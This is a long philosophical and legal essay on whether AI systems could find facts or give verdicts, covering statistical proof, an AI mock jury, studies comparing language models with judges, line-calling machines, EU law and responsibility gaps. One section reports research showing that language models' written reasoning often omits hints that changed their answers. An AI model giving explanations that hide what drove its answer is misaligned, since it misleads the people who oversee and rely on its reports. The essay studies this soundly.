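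### Why a high probability may not be enough

One suggestion is that a machine can only give a probability, and that even a high probability of guilt does not justify a conviction. L. Jonathan Cohen's *The Probable and the Provable* (1977) gives an example. The organisers of a rodeo count 1,000 people in the seats, but only 499 paid, and nobody received a ticket. The organisers sue one spectator for the price of admission. The probability that he didn't pay is 50.1%, and a civil claimant normally has to show only that its claim is more likely true than not, so the organisers should win. By the same reasoning, they could win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid.

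Charles Nesson, a law professor, raised the problem for criminal trials in 1979. In his example, a distant witness sees 25 prisoners in a yard. One hides, and the other 24 kill a guard. The witness cannot tell the prisoners apart. If prosecutors charge one at random, the probability that he took part is 24/25, or 96%. That exceeds the threshold of about 91% implied by Blackstone's ratio, but many philosophers believe that a jury should acquit him. Unlike in a search for rare fraud, the probability of guilt is high, but the evidence still seems to lack something. Yet courts do convict people on eyewitness testimony, which may be less than 96% reliable.

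Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that such evidence lacks a causal connection to the crime. If a witness had seen this prisoner strike the guard, his blow would have helped cause her testimony. But the only evidence about him in particular is that he was in the yard, and he would have been there whether or not he joined the attack.

In 2012 David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher asked instead what the evidence would have been if the defendant were innocent. A witness with a clear view would probably not have accused him, while the evidence from the yard would have been much the same. They connected this to incentives, since a prisoner would gain nothing by staying out of the attack if courts convicted everyone who was in the yard.

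Martin Smith, another philosopher, asks what would need explaining if the evidence were misleading. There must be a reason if an eyewitness accuses the wrong man, such as bad light or a grudge, but nothing needs explaining if a randomly chosen prisoner turns out to be the one who hid, because it had to be one of them.

Other theorists reply that all evidence is probabilistic. We trust eyewitnesses because they are usually right. If 90% of the people whom eyewitnesses accuse are guilty, 10 of every 100 people convicted by a court that always believes them will be innocent, whereas convicting everyone in the yard would be wrong about only 4 in every 100. David Kaye added in 1979 that if the rodeo's organisers could easily have found evidence about this particular spectator but brought none, a court may suspect that the evidence would have helped him, and then the probability is no longer 50.1%.

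The reply shows that insisting on individual evidence can reduce accuracy, but the argument about incentives gives a reason to accept that. For a classifier, the dispute is about what the score is based on. Suppose a model gives Nora a fraud score of 0.96 because of her district and a recent house move. She would have received the same score even if she had filled in the form correctly, just as the prisoner would have been in the yard even if innocent. A score based on signs of forgery in her receipts would be different. A human jury that convicted Nora because of her district would make the same error as the model, so the problem of statistical proof is no reason to think that only people can judge guilt.

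### Resentment and responsibility

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson observed that if someone treads on your hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you will resent him only in the second case. Strawson called resentment, gratitude, indignation and guilt "reactive attitudes" because they respond to the good or ill will that people show in what they do. He thought that holding people responsible consists of being prone to these attitudes towards them, rather than first discovering that they are responsible and then resenting them.

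Strawson's theory explains why fact-finders ask the questions they do. Some pleas, such as "she didn't realise" or "they made her do it", mean the act did not show the ill will it seemed to. If Nora missed a zero, a caseworker has no reason to resent her for it, though he might reasonably resent her for something else. Other pleas concern capacity, such as that she is a small child or has severe dementia. In those cases we tend to give up resentment altogether and take what Strawson called the objective attitude, seeing the person as someone to look after, treat or train.

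If Strawson is right, a machine that cannot resent anyone cannot hold anyone responsible in his sense, but it may still be able to tell when resentment would be fitting. Whether Nora lied, for example, depends on what she meant and believed, and someone can find this out without resenting her, much as a person with no sense of smell can find a gas leak with a detector.

A follower of Strawson could answer that someone who had never felt these attitudes would get the hard cases wrong. He might not be able to tell, for example, whether a curt letter from Nora showed contempt or embarrassment. That is plausible for a person, but a language model has learned from a vast amount of writing by people who have felt both, and only testing could show how often it confuses them. Judges also convict people on days when they feel nothing. Strawson's theory can allow for this if the verdict expresses the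 community's attitudes, but then the verdict does not depend on what the judge feels.

### Reckoning, judgement and the weight of doubt

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing, proposed a different requirement in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He used "reckoning" for the kind of calculation that computers do extremely well, including the pattern-finding of learned systems. Judgement, in his sense, is deliberation that rests on ethical commitment and suits the situation. Someone with judgement cares whether her records match reality. If a customer reports paying Nora $400, a system that only reckons accepts the figure, while a person with judgement knows the customer could be wrong and thinks it matters to find out. Cantwell Smith argued that no method proposed by then, including deep learning, would produce judgement.

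Cantwell Smith's contrast between reckoning and judgement, like Weizenbaum's between deciding and choosing, does not by itself separate people from machines. A tired caseworker who stamps "fraud" on every mismatch is only reckoning. A language model that asks for a bank statement because the customer's figure looks doubtful at least behaves as someone with judgement would. Cantwell Smith could object that the model doesn't care whether the figure is right, but if it checks everything that a person who cared would check, it is hard to say how not caring would make its finding worse.

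Sonali Chakravarti, a professor of government at Wesleyan University who studies juries, uses Cantwell Smith's contrast in *AI is showing up in court cases* (2026). She begins with *Mercy*, a film in which an AI judge gives a police officer accused of murder a "guilt score" of 97.5%. He must lower it to 92% to leave the court alive, a threshold that the prisoner from the yard, at 96%, would not meet. Chakravarti objects that a score measures only the amount of doubt, whereas jurors must also consider what kind of doubt it is. Some doubts may call for more discussion, while others may mean that the evidence is insufficient. She believes that jurors must feel the seriousness of possibly hurting an innocent person and imagine themselves in the defendant's position. She argues that an AI system cannot draw on experience or shared ideals to weigh outcomes.

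She also cites the legal historian James Whitman, who traces the standard of reasonable doubt to medieval Christians who feared that judgement and punishment belonged to God. Requiring a unanimous verdict gave jurors what Whitman calls "moral comfort" by spreading the responsibility among twelve people.

Chakravarti's point about kinds of doubt is a good objection to a bare number, since a score of 0.5 could mean that two good witnesses contradict each other or that nobody has looked for any. It is weaker against a language model, whose output can include what evidence is missing and why it matters. The history also supports her argument less than it seems to. If the standard existed to comfort jurors who feared for their souls, it would be unnecessary for a machine. But people now defend it because it protects defendants, and a court could require the same protection when a machine decides.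 That leaves her claim that jurors should feel the weight of doubt, even if it makes their findings no more accurate, because they owe this to a person they may condemn.

The opposing view is that a finding should be accurate and impartial, and that neither requires feeling. Whether Nora understood the form doesn't depend on how anyone feels about her. Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* puts accuracy first among the things people want from a judge, meaning the ability to identify the right rules and find the facts that trigger them.

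Feelings about a person can distort judgments of responsibility. Katz's *Reducing Sympathy Bias* describes an experiment in which judges decided whether an immigrant who pasted a fake visa into a genuine passport had forged an identification document. Half of them read that the immigrant wanted to earn money for his daughter's liver transplant. The others read that someone had hired him to track down a person who had stolen from a drug cartel. His purpose was irrelevant to the definition of forgery, but it influenced the judges' answers.

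U.S. Supreme Court justice William Brennan, quoted on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, considered a judge's sensitivity to her own passionate responses desirable as well as inevitable. Sympathy might help by directing attention, since a judge who feels sorry for Nora may search harder for the old forms that would clear her. But she may search less hard on behalf of a claimant she dislikes, whereas an impartial fact-finder would look for such forms in every case.

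The case for judging without feeling is strongest when the question is what Nora did and believed. If she lied because she was about to lose her home, how much blame she deserves is a different sort of question, and there may be no fact to check the answer against.

### Three language models as a jury

UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025) describes a mock trial held at the University of North Carolina in October 2025 with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok as the jury. The fictional defendant, Henry Justus, was a 17-year-old Black student accused of helping in a robbery at school. Victor Fehler, a 15-year-old white student, testified that Justus had stood behind him with a menacing stare while someone else demanded his money. Fehler said he would have had a chance to run away if Justus had not been there. Justus testified that he had never moved towards Fehler and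 knew nothing about a robbery. The dispute was therefore partly about what Justus had done, but mainly about whether he had shared the robber's intention.

Law students played the lawyers and witnesses without a script. A librarian had their words transcribed and fed to the models in real time, and the models then discussed the case over several rounds for nearly 13 minutes, according to Cade in *UNC Law holds mock AI jury*. ChatGPT at first leaned towards conviction because Fehler had identified Justus immediately and consistently. Claude favoured acquittal from the start, arguing that being present and reacting ambiguously under stress did not prove a shared intention. Grok called itself torn. After the discussion, ChatGPT changed its position, Grok agreed, and the verdict was a unanimous "not guilty".

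Joseph Kennedy, the law professor who designed and presided over the trial, based it on a juvenile case in which he had been the defence lawyer. The judge in that case convicted quickly, and the North Carolina Court of Appeals upheld the conviction.

The models and the judge had different evidence, so the two outcomes do not show that either made a mistake. The real teenager's lawyer had adapted the facts, and students played the witnesses. The models also had only a transcript. The student who prosecuted noticed that she was watching her tone of voice and body language, which a transcript does not record. A single trial also cannot show whether ChatGPT changed its vote because the other models had better arguments or because neither agreed with it. Someone could test this by repeating the deliberation many times, with the other two models sometimes arguing for conviction on the same evidence.

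Matthew Kotzen, a philosopher who spoke on a panel after the trial, pointed out that the models had given confidence scores of around 0.55 while describing themselves as undecided. If 0.55 was a probability of guilt, it was far below proof beyond reasonable doubt, and a juror who understood the standard should have voted to acquit. Eisha Jain, a law professor on the panel, said that jurors draw on their own lives, for example how they made judgements at 15. Landymore reports in *Law School Tests Trial With Jury Made Up of ChatGPT, Grok* that another professor, Eric Muller, warned that developers will try to repair each such defect, adding backstories to stand in for experience and a video feed so that models can read body language. Objections based on what current models lack may therefore soon stop applying.

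A much larger experiment by Wu shows how little one case can establish. Twenty models each played twelve jurors with different backgrounds and politics in 500 invented criminal cases. Each case had four versions, which produced 960 decisions per case, and all 960 agreed in only 3 cases. Wu had chosen controversial cases and jurors from across the political spectrum, so much of this disagreement was by design. But the models also reacted differently to the same material, so a defendant's chances may depend on which models are on the jury. On a severity scale from 0 to 15, a statement from the defendant lowered Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts by 0.55 on average and raised Qwen3's by 0.59.

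### Language models and federal judges

Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago compared a language model with real judges under more controlled conditions. They used an experiment from Spamann and Klöhn's *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), in which U.S. federal judges had 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. Spamann and Klöhn varied how sympathetic the defendant was, in ways that had no legal relevance, and whether a precedent supported the lower court's decision or went against it.

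Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more, but it had no detectable effect. The rate at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants, though the exact size of that difference is uncertain because there were only 31 judges. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024), Spamann and Klöhn reported the opposite pattern among 91 students from elite law schools, who were influenced by the precedent but not by sympathy.

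In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which behaved like the students. They also tried to make it behave more like the judges, for example by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule or telling it to consider sympathy. Its responses mentioned the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Claude drafted and Posner and Saran lightly edited, attributes this to the model's architecture, but the experiment cannot show that because training could produce the same behavior.

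In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner described a follow-up. It used a car accident case from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022), in which 61 federal judges had to decide which state's law applied. D'Amato had wanted computers to begin with this sort of question. Klerman and Spamann had varied where the court sat, where the accident happened and which side was more sympathetic. They found only weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions, and no evidence that sympathy did. The language models, which included GPT-5, applied the rules without a mistake. Posner and Saran counted any departure from the law as a mistake, but acknowledged that some legal standards leave a judge discretion to depart from the obvious reading.

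The war crimes appeal was about a point of law, and the accident case was a civil one. Neither experiment was about what someone had done or intended, so the results are weak evidence of how well a model would judge Nora. They bear more directly on whether models weigh a rule against the justice of the particular case. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared three models from 2024 and 2025 with laypeople and legal professionals, using about 50,000 decisions. People tended to balance the two. The models mostly ignored justice when told to follow the law, and ignored the law when told to do justice. Asking them to consider sympathy or to predict what judges would do made them somewhat more flexible, but still far more rigid than people.

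This is some evidence that those models did not choose in the thick sense, since the instruction had largely settled which consideration would count. It doesn't show that they judged badly. Posner asked his audience whether they would want law students to be judges, and most people would probably say no for sentencing or a hard appeal. But a law student who ignores the daughter's liver transplant when deciding whether a fake visa makes a passport a forgery is doing what the law requires.

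### Whether the stated reasons produce the finding

Spamann and Klöhn found that the judges' written reasons in the war crimes experiment discussed the precedent, which had made no detectable difference, and never mentioned the defendant's characteristics, which had made a large one. Katz found something similar among 339 legal practitioners. One question was whether leaving plastic water dispensers outdoors counted as littering. The water was for hikers in one version and for drug smugglers in the other. Sympathy affected the practitioners' answers in two of the four cases, even when their written reasons did not mention the facts that had aroused it.

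Language models also give explanations that leave out what influenced their answers. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts an early demonstration in which researchers added text that hinted at a particular answer. The hint shifted the models' answers, but their written reasoning never mentioned it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Anthropic researchers inserted six types of hint into questions from standard tests. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, two models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

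*Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) examined legal reasons in particular, by keeping the facts of a case the same, switching the legal article and checking whether a model's verdict changed. If prison staff read a prisoner's medical letters without his consent, for example, a model should probably find a violation of Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, but not of Article 3, which prohibits torture. Switching between these two articles changed the verdict in 31% to 59% of cases, depending on the model. But across all the tests, the models named the correct legal authority in at least two thirds of their answers, and some always did.

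A model can be right to give the same verdict under both articles, because the facts may violate both or neither. The study also used only about 30 cases per model for each comparison, and its seven models were fairly small and freely downloadable. But rewording the question, while keeping the same article and facts, changed the verdict in 14% to 23% of cases. Some verdicts that seemed to change because of the law may therefore have changed because of the wording, which would count against these models on Fischer and Ravizza's test of receptivity to reasons.

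Developers can train a model so that its written reasoning has more influence on its answers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that such training usually improves one particular measure of this influence and that the gains may not carry over to other measures.

In his 2026 lecture, Posner said that one obstacle to replacing judges with a model is that the reasons it gives can differ from the real basis of its decisions. The same was true of the judges in the war crimes experiment. An appeal does not usually fix this, because the court asks whether the stated reasons support the verdict. A judge who convicted Nora because she disliked Nora's accent could still write a sound judgment about paint and van hire.

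Hidden causes of a decision are easier to look for in a model than in a judge. An agency could run Nora's case 100 times with her receipts and 100 times without them, or change the district or her name. If the model's explanation is that the receipts decided the matter, but it reaches the same findings at the same rate without them, the explanation is probably false. Nobody can do this with a judge, who would remember the first version, so Spamann and Klöhn had to compare different judges. Their method can show that sympathy influenced the judges as a group, but not that it influenced the judge in any particular defendant's case.

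## Who gives the verdict, and who answers for it

The three language models in the North Carolina mock trial agreed on "not guilty", but this did not acquit anyone because they had no authority to give a verdict. That authority depends on rules about offices and procedures, and a person or machine can reason very well without having it.

### Saying "guilty" in the right office

The philosopher J. L. Austin studied utterances that do something instead of describing something, such as naming a ship. In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), he called one group of these utterances verdictives, after the verdicts of juries, arbitrators and umpires. A verdictive gives a finding about a fact or value that is hard to be certain about. Some verdictives are unofficial, like a mechanic's estimate, but official ones change a person's status. In Austin's words, "a jury's finding makes a convicted felon".

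When a jury foreman says "guilty", the defendant becomes guilty in law, but a man in the public gallery who says the same word changes nothing, even if he saw the crime himself. Austin explained that an official utterance works only if there is an accepted procedure and the right person carries it out correctly and completely, in the right circumstances. Otherwise the act is void, which Austin called a misfire.

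Austin treated insincerity differently. A juror who votes to acquit a man she believes to be guilty abuses the procedure, but the acquittal is not void. A verdict can therefore take effect without the belief it normally expresses. Anyone who says a machine cannot give a verdict because it believes nothing has to explain why a missing belief matters more in a machine than in a juror. One answer is that the insincere juror understood the question and decided how to vote, which is close to the mental process the majority in *Pintarich* required. But a legislature can drop that requirement, as Australia's did for business names.

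Austin also thought an official verdict can be right or wrong on the evidence. An umpire who gives a batsman out makes him out, but spectators can still sensibly argue that the umpire was mistaken.

### Final but not infallible

In *The Concept of Law*, H. L. A. Hart uses the example of a scorer in a game to explain how a ruling can be both binding and mistaken. He imagines players who keep the score themselves and sometimes disagree about it. They then appoint a scorer whose rulings are final. The scoring rule stays the same, and the scorer has a duty to apply it. A player's statement of the score is now unofficial, but it may still be correct when the scorer is wrong.

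Hart distinguished an ordinary game, in which the scorer has a rule to apply, from "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer says it is. Players can tolerate occasional mistakes and still be playing the original game. If the mistakes become frequent, either the players will stop accepting the rulings or the game will have changed. Michigan came close to scorer's discretion with MiDAS, since the agency enforced automated findings that it later reversed in the great majority of the cases it reviewed.

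### A machine whose call is final

In tennis, a machine now has something like the scorer's position. With live electronic line calling, cameras track the ball, a computer works out where it landed, and a recorded voice calls "out" or "fault". Silence means the ball was in. Wimbledon replaced all its line judges with such a system in 2025. Players cannot challenge its calls, and the umpire cannot overrule them.

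The system can make mistakes because its measurements have a small margin of error. At a tournament in Madrid in April 2025, Alexander Zverev photographed a mark in the clay that seemed to show that a ball the system had judged in was out. The call stood, and the umpire gave Zverev a warning for taking the picture.

The output is official because the tournament's rules make it official. If a club member set up the same cameras beside a public court, their output would have no more authority than the man in the gallery. That authority doesn't depend on whether the system understands tennis or on who wrote its program.

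It is more natural, however, to say that the tournament uses the system to make the ruling. The rules do not make the system an official. If players agreed to settle doubtful points by tossing a coin, nobody would call the coin an umpire.

### The Wimbledon match of 6 July 2025

Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova was serving to Sonay Kartal on Centre Court, at four games all in the first set, and needed one point to win the game. Kartal hit a ball that television replays showed was clearly out, but no voice called it. The umpire, Nico Helwerth, stopped play and phoned to ask whether the system was working.

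The All England Club, which runs Wimbledon, later explained that the operators had mistakenly switched the system off on part of the court for one game. The system missed three calls during that game. Helwerth made two of them himself, not knowing it was off.

Under the protocol, the umpire makes the call if the system fails to, and orders a replay if he cannot tell where the ball landed. Helwerth ordered a replay. Kartal won the point and then the game. Pavlyuchenkova complained that the officials had stolen the game from her, although she went on to win the match.

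The ball was out, whatever anybody called. The machine had made no finding, because its silence means "in" only while the system is running. Similarly, a Michigan claimant's silence meant little if she had never seen the questionnaire. Pavlyuchenkova said Helwerth told her afterwards that he too had seen the ball out. If so, he had reached a conclusion but did not act on it, whereas in *Pintarich* a letter went out although nobody had reached a conclusion about the interest. His order to replay the point was still binding. A written rule had transferred the authority to call the ball from the machine to him, and would have done so even if he had been looking the other way.

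### Whether a legislature could do this for guilt

On Austin's and Hart's accounts, a legislature could enact that the output of a certain program makes a person guilty in law. The UK Parliament has already gone part of the way with the Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022, under which people accused of certain minor offences can plead guilty online and agree to an automatic conviction and a fixed penalty, with no magistrate involved. The Act left ministers to choose the offences and the starting date, and a magistrates' court can set aside an unjust conviction. The software weighs no evidence, because the defendant has already admitted the offence, but it produces a conviction without any person having to pronounce it.

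Machine verdicts in contested cases would face constitutional obstacles in many countries. The Sixth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution guarantees a jury in serious criminal cases, and Congress cannot remove that right by an ordinary statute. Germany's constitution entrusts judicial power to judges. The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal, and in *Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v. Iceland* (2020) the European Court of Human Rights held that such a tribunal must consist of judges chosen on merit. The people who drafted these texts surely had human beings in mind. Machine verdicts would be unlawful in these places now, but countries can amend their constitutions and leave treaties.

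Hart's theory suggests a more basic limit. He thought a legal system exists only if its officials generally accept its basic rules as standards for their own conduct. Software may conform to a rule without accepting it as a standard. A single program that issued verdicts would not endanger the system, because legislators, prosecutors and appeal judges would still accept the law as a standard and could use it to correct the program. If software replaced every official, it would be much less clear that anyone was following the law.

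A legislature also has reasons not to do this. A line call depends only on where the ball landed, and no excuse can change that. The players chose to enter the tournament, and a mistake usually loses them a point. A murder verdict depends on intention, capacity and excuses, and it condemns someone who did not choose to be tried. A speeding fine is much closer to a line call. For murder or speeding, a statute can make a person legally guilty, but it cannot make her deserve blame, so an official who relied on the machine's verdict to condemn her would still need it to be correct.

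### The law in late 2026

According to *Recital 61* of the EU's AI Act, AI may support judges but should not replace them, and "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A recital is part of a law's preamble, so it helps courts interpret the articles but imposes no duty by itself. It is also unclear whether "human-driven" describes a judge who signs nearly every draft the software gives her.

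The Act sets binding rules for high-risk systems, including requirements for risk management and human oversight. Annex III of the Act classes systems that help judges research facts and law, or apply the law to a case, as high-risk. Software that only anonymises judgments is not included. The European Commission gives the example of a system that searches past decisions for similar cases and prepares suggestions and text for the final ruling. The Commission treats the whole system as high-risk because the combined outputs may materially influence the result, so a supplier cannot avoid the rules by presenting each module as harmless. The EU's highest court reasoned similarly about SCHUFA's scores when it asked how strongly a lender relied on them.

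These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days before that date. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the systems in Annex III, which include those for courts. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

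In a December 2022 opinion, China's Supreme People's Court encouraged judges to use AI for assistance but ruled that it may never replace them in deciding cases, however far the technology advances. The High Court of Kerala, in India, went further. Its July 2025 policy for district courts forbids judges to use AI tools to reach any finding or judgment.

Abu Dhabi's Judicial Department is introducing an AI platform to support judicial decisions. A tool called Judicial Assistant analyses certain types of case for prosecutors and criminal courts, recommends decisions and drafts judgments with references to legislation and precedent. The recommendations are not binding, and the judge or prosecutor makes the final decision. In July 2026 the newspaper Aletihad reported the department's plan to start the first phase in September and roll out the platform over 18 months. *Abu Dhabi Judicial Department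 launches first phase of Judicial AI Platform* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM, confirms that the first phase has begun.

That safeguard depends on how often judges reject the recommendations, and WAM gives no figures for this. The tool also serves prosecutors as well as courts. If it recommended a prosecution and later recommended a conviction in the same case, the judge could mistake a repeated error for two opinions that agree.

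*UAE Ministry of Justice leads shift towards agentic AI* (Gulf News, 2026) describes a separate system at the UAE's federal Ministry of Justice. AI agents support five of the seven stages in reviewing a case, up to a preliminary draft of the judgment, and judges alone handle the other two. The ministry reports that reviewing a case file now takes hours instead of days. A judge who saves that time by reading a summary knows mainly what the software selected, so it is harder for her to notice what it left out.

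### A judge accused of leaving a ruling to AI

T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer with a family case in Nevada, sued the judge in that case, Mari Parlade, for allegedly letting AI decide. According to Yona's *No Can Sue*, he became suspicious after Parlade denied five of his motions together as frivolous, on the ground that they lacked the required words "memorandum of points and authorities". Phillips said the words were there, only not in capitals, and inferred that a machine had missed them and nobody had checked.

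This is weak evidence, because a language model would normally recognise the phrase with or without capitals. A simple case-sensitive text search would make that mistake, and so might a clerk in a hurry. Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made by AI*, adds that no fact in the federal court's decision supports the claim that Parlade used AI at all. In its *Order to Show Cause* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada counted this as at least Phillips's tenth federal case alleging misconduct connected with the state courts, and he had won none of the others.

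In *Phillips v. Parlade*, Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the suit on 12 August 2026 without deciding whether the allegation was true. American judges are immune from claims for damages over their judicial acts, even mistaken or malicious ones, unless they clearly had no jurisdiction. Phillips argued that a ruling made "without any discretionary human thought" was not a judicial act. Navarro applied a four-factor test: whether the act is a normal judicial function, whether the events took place in the judge's chambers, whether the dispute centred on a case before the judge, and whether it arose from dealings with the judge in an official capacity. She held that Parlade was immune because issuing a ruling is clearly a normal judicial function, the dispute was about Phillips's own case, and nobody alleged that anything had happened outside Parlade's chambers.

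None of these factors concerns how a judge reached her ruling. The result of the test would have been the same if Parlade had read every page of the motions. A judge's immunity therefore does not show whether she or the software made the decision.

James Michael Shull, a Virginia judge, tossed a coin to settle a dispute between parents over a child's Christmas visits. Ordering visits is also a normal judicial function, so Navarro's test would probably protect him from a claim for damages, but nobody would infer that he had weighed the parents' arguments. The Supreme Court of Virginia removed him from office in 2007, partly because of the coin toss.

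A judge who is immune from lawsuits can still be held accountable. In Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order Is Covered by Judicial Immunity, Court Rules* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh points out that a litigant can still object to a judge's reliance on AI in a state appeal or in disciplinary proceedings. If Phillips was right about what happened, the software produced the finding, but the verdict was still Parlade's because it took effect through her office.

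### Matthias's responsibility gap

The problem is harder when a machine's finding is wrong and nobody seems to be at fault. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines will regularly produce such cases.

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she can know enough about its behaviour and has enough control over it.
2. A machine that goes on learning in use changes its own rules, so its makers and operators cannot, in principle, predict or control what it will do.
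3. The machine itself is not a fit subject of responsibility.

Nobody, therefore, is responsible for some of what such machines do. Matthias thought it unrealistic to stop using them, so society would have to face this gap.

The argument applies best to the continual learner. Developers can test a frozen classifier for as long as they like before anyone uses it, and it won't change afterwards.

Matthias's conclusion is also very different from the argument from programming, whose defenders trace everything the machine does back to its programmers. He thought that learning breaks this chain, at least for responsibility. Someone who says both that the programmers made the decision and that nobody could have known what the machine would do has to give up one claim or explain how both can be true.

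The first step is the weakest, because it is unclear how much a person has to know to be at fault. A drug company cannot predict which patient will suffer a side effect, but it can measure how often patients do, and we blame it if it doesn't. Similarly, an agency that did not foresee a wrong finding about Dana is still at fault if it could have found out that its software often accuses honest people and did not check. That leaves a gap only where the software's makers and users tested it carefully, watched the results and still could not have expected the harm.

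### Designers and officials

Williams (2022), in *Can Machines Be Morally Responsible?*, considers a discriminatory system whose creators appear faultless and whose users approved its judgements without noticing the pattern. One suggestion is that the creators should still answer for the harm, because they accepted that risk when they went into the business. They might have to pay a fine or retrain the system.

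This can compensate the victims, but it doesn't show that the creators deserve blame. The law often separates compensation from blame by making a company pay for a defective product even if it took all reasonable care. It would also be odd to make the designers of a fraud model pay all the compensation if the agency had set the threshold at 0.3 against their advice.

Another suggestion in Williams is that responsibility lies with the person who relies on the output, who should know about possible biases and check for them. Laws that reserve the final decision to a human are attractive partly because they provide such a person. It is fair to blame her if she had the means to disagree. A caseworker who sees Nora's receipts and earlier forms, has an hour to read them and can reject the software's finding is responsible for adopting it. If she sees only the word "fraud" and must clear 120 files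 in an eight-hour day, she has four minutes for each, and her signature adds very little to the software's finding.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in the second position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because they take the blame for a system they had little control over. Helwerth was partly in this position at Wimbledon, since spectators saw him get the point wrong but did not see the operators who had switched off the system without telling him. He still had the authority to call the ball out, so if he saw where it landed, some of the blame was fairly his.

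Williams also mentions a fund, paid for by creators, users or both, to compensate people harmed by a system. Williams favours some mixture of all these arrangements. A fund could pay Dana back quickly without a long dispute about fault, but it would not by itself correct her record or change the software.

### The institution as an agent

In *Group Agency*, List and Pettit offer another candidate, the institution itself. They argue that a group can hold views that are not simply the views of most of its members. Suppose three officials must decide whether a claimant committed fraud, which requires both that her figure was false and that she meant to mislead the agency.

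| | Was the figure false? | Did she mean to mislead? | Fraud? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Official B | Yes | No | No |
| Official C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each official's answers are consistent. (C thinks she tried to mislead the agency but happened to give a true figure.) Yet the majority answers are inconsistent, since most officials accept each element of fraud but most deny that there was any fraud. If the agency votes on the elements and draws its conclusion from those votes, it will find fraud, although two of its three officials believe she didn't commit it. The finding then belongs to the agency in a way that it doesn't belong to most of its officials.

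List and Pettit hold that responsibility requires a moral choice, understanding and control. A benefits agency can have all three even when no individual in it does. It can choose whether to use a program, have staff investigate a random sample of the program's findings, and switch the program off. Although the developer may never see the claimants and the caseworker may never see the error rate, the agency can arrange for somebody to see both.

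The *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster illustrates the argument for holding groups responsible as well as individuals. The ferry left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the prosecution of the company for manslaughter collapsed because the court could not attribute the necessary guilt to any one senior manager. If only individuals can be responsible, an organisation can divide its work so that nobody does enough wrong to be blamed for the result.

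List and Pettit argue that a group's responsibility adds to its members' responsibility and does not replace it, so individuals cannot escape blame by pointing to the institution. An official who ignored a report of false accusations is still to blame for that. Punishing a public body is also difficult because taxpayers fund any fine or settlement, as they did the $20 million that Michigan agreed to pay. An agency can answer for its mistakes in other ways, such as reopening cases, explaining what went wrong and dismissing the people who knew.

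In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List applied the comparison to machines. He suggested that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can function as moral agents or somebody has accepted liability for them. Under that proposal, a legislature that gave a program's output the force of a verdict would have to name the body responsible for wrong verdicts before the program convicted anyone.
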